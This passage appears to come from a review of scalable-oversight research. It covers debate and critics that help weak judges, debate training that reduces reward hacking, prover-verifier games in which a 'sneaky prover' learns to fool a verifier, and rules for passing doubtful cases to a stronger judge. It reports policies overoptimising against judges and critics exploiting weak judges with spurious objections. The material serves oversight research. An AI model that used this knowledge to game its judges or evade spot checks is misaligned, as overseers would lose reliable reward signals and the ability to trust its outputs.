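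Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the benefit of debate over answering alone depended on the task. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On maths, science and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemma 7B worse.

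Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting the model's answer if it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it if it was right. This trade-off is probably good for training, since accepting wrong answers reinforces them in the policy, but the study did not train a policy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models and let the second model agree with the answer if it thought the answer was right. In the baseline, the first model solved a problem and defended its solution without a critic. The table compares the two setups by the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. For each kind of answer, F1 combines the share the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict.

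| Answering model and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in F1 score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

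The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the criticism, which it summarised instead of checking. Before using a critic, a developer could test whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims, although five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

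Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Training a policy through debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a policy this way. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 67% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

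The same policy wrote a solution and then, under a different prompt, a criticism of it. The judge gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight accepted the answer, the solution earned a reward of 0.75 and the criticism 0.25. The policy's real accuracy was measured with an answer key, which was not used in this training.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
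|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. After the peak, the policy trained with the judge alone overoptimised and lost accuracy. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer, and the policy kept its gains. This later difference matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

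An even weaker judge led to faster overoptimisation, but letting the policy reply to the criticism offset this. The reply may therefore matter more during training than it did for Elasky and colleagues, who tested only fixed models.

Critics can exploit a weak judge too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and persuaded the judge to reject almost every answer. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, but it also leaves less room to explain a complicated error. They mention similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made the policy more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues believe that trained critics will usually exploit the judge in this way unless something restrains them.

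All of these results with newer models come from maths, code and logic puzzles. A critic can show that a claim is false or badly supported, but it has no better access to the policy's beliefs than the judge does, unless it is a copy of the policy and has an incentive to reveal them.

### Solutions that a small verifier can check

Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

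Their method trains a helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. One language model plays both provers. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using examples from all earlier rounds, and then the provers train against the improved verifier. An answer key, rather than the verifier, determines which solutions are correct.

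Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though training used only a small model as the reader.

The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but a verifier with only a ten-thousandth made training unstable. After the first round, none of the attacks Kirchner and colleagues tried could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

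A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the failure. If they are right, a judge somewhat smaller than the policy could sometimes judge better than a copy of the policy.

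The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver doesn't change, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy for clarity. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check and the system remained as accurate, but the researchers have not yet measured the benefit with human readers.

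### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A small judge can pass some cases to a stronger one. Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme did this in a simple way, sending every answer the lie detector flagged to an expensive labeller. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out a general rule for when a weaker judge should accept an answer, reject it or pass it on. The rule treats the stronger judge's verdict as correct, whether that judge is a person, a program or a larger model.

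Suppose the cheap judge gives each answer a score w, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Passing the case on costs 1. Let the cost of accepting a wrong answer be 10 and the cost of rejecting a correct one be 4. The expected cost of each choice is then:

- accept: 10 × (1 − w)
- reject: 4 × w
- pass on: 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, and rejecting does when w is below 0.25. Between the two thresholds, the case should go to the stronger judge. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule always has this form if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are correct.

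The thresholds are reliable only if the scores are calibrated. If only 60% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are correct, accepting one has an expected loss of 4 instead of 0.5. A scalar reward model's scores have no common zero, so a developer must first convert them into probabilities, using answers that the stronger judge has checked.

Calibrated scores also need to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. The earlier example, in which 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, shows why. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and gives only a yes or a no, so the calibrated score is the share of accepted answers that are correct for a yes, and the share of rejected answers that are correct for a no.

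| True negative rate | Score for a "yes" | Score for a "no" | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 698 of 1,000 |
| 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

With the better rate, the system can reject 302 answers without further checks, but even a "yes" is too uncertain to accept. With the worse rate, every case still goes to the stronger judge, so using the weaker judge first doesn't reduce the stronger judge's workload. The worse rate comes from a judge evaluating a stronger model's answers, so escalation may reduce that workload least when the policy is furthest ahead of the weaker judge.

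A developer may not know whether the scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds after each verdict from the stronger judge. The developer sets limits on the share of wrong answers the system accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. The algorithm also sends the stronger judge a small random sample of the cases where the weaker judge is confident, because otherwise it would never detect the weaker judge's confident mistakes.

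The lie-detector scheme had no such spot checks. Its expensive labellers reviewed only the answers that the detector flagged, so they couldn't notice the lies it missed.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on competition maths and on small sudoku puzzles, where it checked each digit a model proposed. With the stronger judge alone, the model solved 44.2% of the sudokus, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, or 46% fewer. With the weaker judge alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the weaker judge's scores were less decisive, the algorithm reached 60% with 2 checks per problem, while the stronger judge alone reached 63.5% with 2.8.

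They prove that both error rates stay close to their targets over a long run, however inaccurate the cheap judge is and even if the answers change in response to earlier verdicts. In principle, the proof covers a policy in training. If the policy learned to fool the cheap judge, the spot checks would reveal the errors and the threshold for accepting its verdicts would rise, so more cases would go to the stronger judge. Nobody has tested this in a training run, and the savings could disappear.

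The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. A judge could meet its targets overall while accepting most of the wrong answers in one subject, and a policy could learn to exploit that. The algorithm uses only the score, so it can't set a stricter threshold for history than for arithmetic. Kiyani and colleagues leave question-dependent thresholds to future work.
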